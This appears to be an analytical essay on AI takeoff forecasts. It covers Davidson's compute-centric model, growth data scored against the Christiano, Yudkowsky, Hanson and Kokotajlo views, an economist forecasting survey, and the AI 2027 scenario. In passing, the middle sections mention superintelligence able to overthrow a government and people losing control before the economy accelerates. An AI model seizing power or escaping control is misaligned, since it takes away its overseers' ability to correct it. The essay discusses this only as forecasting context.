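The strength of the feedback depends on how far plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. If AI takes over half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. Davidson's best guess was that output could reach at most eight times its original level, because extra AI work on some tasks partly compensates for limited human work on others. Under Amdahl's law, which assumes no such compensation, output would only double.

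With feedback, Davidson's best-guess settings gave a takeoff of about five years. When he varied the settings to reflect his uncertainty, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043.

These figures describe a capability takeoff, and the model ignores delays in deployment. Davidson expected the impact takeoff to be slower. He thought AI might need about ten years to go from doing a fifth of the economy's tasks to doing nearly all of them, provided it did what people wanted. He expected much shorter delays within AI research.

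### What has changed since 2023

Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years, or grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which he called conservative. Two years later, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett put the growth at a factor of three to four a year, and gave the same rate for the computing power that companies use for experiments. If computing power for training grew equally fast, effective compute would grow by a factor of 9 to 16 a year. A 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would then close in 3.3 to 4.2 years, even without further acceleration from AI.

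However, training runs may not have grown that fast. Kokotajlo now works with a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Its best guess in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) was that no leading company had carried out a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it stressed that it was very unsure. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looked increasingly doubtful. That is a problem for Davidson's whole method, because models have continued to improve quickly.

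METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, which suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Davidson had expected AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

Nobody knows whether AI has passed Davidson's 20% starting point. The freelance test can't show this because its projects are not a representative sample of cognitive work, and Davidson warned that the share would be hard to measure. His model is therefore much less useful for estimating how much of a takeoff remains than for estimating how long one lasts.

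### Scoring the takeoff views against growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US economy grew by an average of 2.39% a year from 2021 to 2025, a rate at which output doubles in about 29 years. Christiano's slow takeoff requires world output to double in four years, and no such acceleration has begun. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until takeoff, and growth so far appears to fit his view better.

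Christiano's defenders can reply that the decisive period has not started. His arithmetic example begins with growth of 2%, so growth of 2.39% fits the early part of his scenario as well as it fits Yudkowsky's. The reply is sound, so the growth figures to date do not test either scenario.

But there may not be enough time for a slow takeoff. If world output grows by 3% a year for three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth to complete a doubling, which is almost a one-year doubling. If overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives in the next year or two, weaker AI will have hardly changed the economy by then, and Christiano's 2018 forecast will have been wrong. If it arrives in 2040, a four-year doubling could easily come first.

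Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*.

Some of the other predictions can already be checked. Christiano correctly expected steadily more useful products, but his revenue forecast for Codex, which started below $10 million a year, greatly underestimated how well such products would sell. Claude Code, a later product of the same kind, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Yudkowsky also deserves some credit, because he expected little economic effect but named coding assistants as a likely exception.

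Hanson's forecast that job data would reveal an approaching revolution early fits events less well. If METR is right, AI research has sped up a great deal while national job data have shown almost no effect. Kokotajlo's expectation that alarm and visible research progress might come before faster growth fits best so far. Growth figures can't test his main claim, that people might lose control before the economy accelerates.

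### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

Karger and colleagues, from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Chicago Fed and several universities, asked people to forecast AI's progress and its economic effects separately. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with strong records of accuracy, and 401 members of the public. They completed the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, taking eight hours on average.

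Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, whether or not anyone used AI for that work.

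Economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance on average, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States. Its "AI experts" group combines company employees and policy researchers. Labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

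| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Growth in the rapid scenario | Participation in 2050 | Participation in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.3% a year up to 2030. They expected labour force participation to be about 59% by then and to fall to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Growth of 3.5% a year doubles output in 20 years, so the typical economist expects nothing close to Christiano's slow takeoff, even with machines that outperform people at most tasks.

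The medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. Combining the economists' individual ranges for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress gives an 80% range from just under 45% to almost 65%. The low end would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

Economists most often gave slow and uneven adoption as the reason for their modest forecasts, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. The study is therefore good evidence that economists expect slow adoption, but not independent evidence that they are right. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest.

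The forecasts of AI progress also became outdated quickly. METR's measurements suggest that, on well-defined software tasks, models reached the slow scenario's programming standard for 2030 around the time the survey closed. Cheap, reliable household robots are much further behind. But new forecasts of AI progress would resolve only part of the respondents' disagreement about the long-run economy. Karger and colleagues found that this disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how soon such AI would arrive.

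### Research first or ordinary jobs first

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI research is automated first. A fictional American company concentrates on AI that can speed up its own research, automates all its coding, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

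They graded their scenario in February 2026 by dividing the actual pace of progress by the pace it predicted. Across their measures, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, though other reasonable ways of averaging gave figures as high as 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on a coding benchmark was 74.5%, below the 85% they had expected. AI's contribution to research was also behind, partly because they decided they had overestimated it at the start.

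In August the same group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. METR then published its assessment, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

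They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A forecast that moves this much after one report shares the report's weaknesses. If METR's figure of 1.9 is right but AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, AI alone accounts for a speed-up of less than 1.45 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

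Erdil and Barnett expect the opposite order. In 2025 they gave three reasons. First, research contributes less to the economy than people assume, accounting for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. Second, American employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more money in automating ordinary work. Third, research is hard to automate fully. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job required only abstract reasoning, and argued that by the time AI could do the other eight, it could also do most routine jobs.

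They doubted that automated AI research could sustain a rapid acceleration by itself, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. In American manufacturing, machines and workers substitute poorly for each other. If computing power and researchers substitute as poorly in AI research, a software-only acceleration would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. They therefore predicted that several highly disruptive waves of automation would displace workers on a large scale before AI transformed science or growth.

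Their argument about economic value is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether AI research or other work will be automated first. AI companies could automate their own research first even if most of the money is in automating other work, because they can use a model internally as soon as it is ready. The medical scientist is also a poor proxy for an AI researcher, because AI researchers rarely handle tissue samples. Their point about computing power is stronger, and Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic gives it some support.

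Events in 2026 fit the research-first order better. AI research appears to have accelerated, while the waves of job displacement that Epoch AI described have not arrived. But AI has not taken over the research, so either AI research or other work could still be fully automated first.

The two sides have moved closer together. In a November discussion recorded in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

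### How to weight the indicators

How much weight forecasters should give employment figures, revenue or a research benchmark depends on what they think causes the gap between AI capability and job automation, and on which work they expect AI to automate first.

| View | Economic indicators | Technical indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption explains the gap | Little weight for when powerful AI arrives, heavy weight for when jobs disappear | Heavy weight for when powerful AI arrives |
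| Missing abilities explain the gap | Moderate weight, because willing employers would soon use AI that had the abilities | Heavy weight on trials of whole jobs and on-the-job learning, little on self-contained tasks |
| AI automates its own research first | Little weight, because large effects on jobs may come too late | Heavy weight on the speed of research and the share of it that AI does |
| AI automates ordinary jobs first | Heavy weight on employment, wages and adoption | More weight on tests of everyday work than on tests of research |

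AI revenue rises when customers find AI useful, long before they cut staff. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. In August it made three estimates of when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, based respectively on revenue, coding speed-up and METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo's three estimates gave similar dates, but this is only mildly reassuring because he chose the settings for all of them.

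Tracking the automation of AI research takes more detail than a single speed-up figure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Repeating the ratings would show whether AI is starting to choose research directions or only getting faster at writing code. The ratings are judgments, as Frey and Osborne's labels were, but researchers can check the new ratings within months.

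A sharp fall in office employment would be strong evidence of capable AI on every view in the table, but steady employment is reassuring only to the extent that a forecaster expects ordinary jobs to be automated first. Few forecasters will be certain of any one view. Someone who gives that order a 50% chance should lower their estimate of near-term danger much less in response to steady employment than someone who is sure of it. They should also treat a measured acceleration in AI research as a reason to move the date earlier, even if nobody has lost a job.
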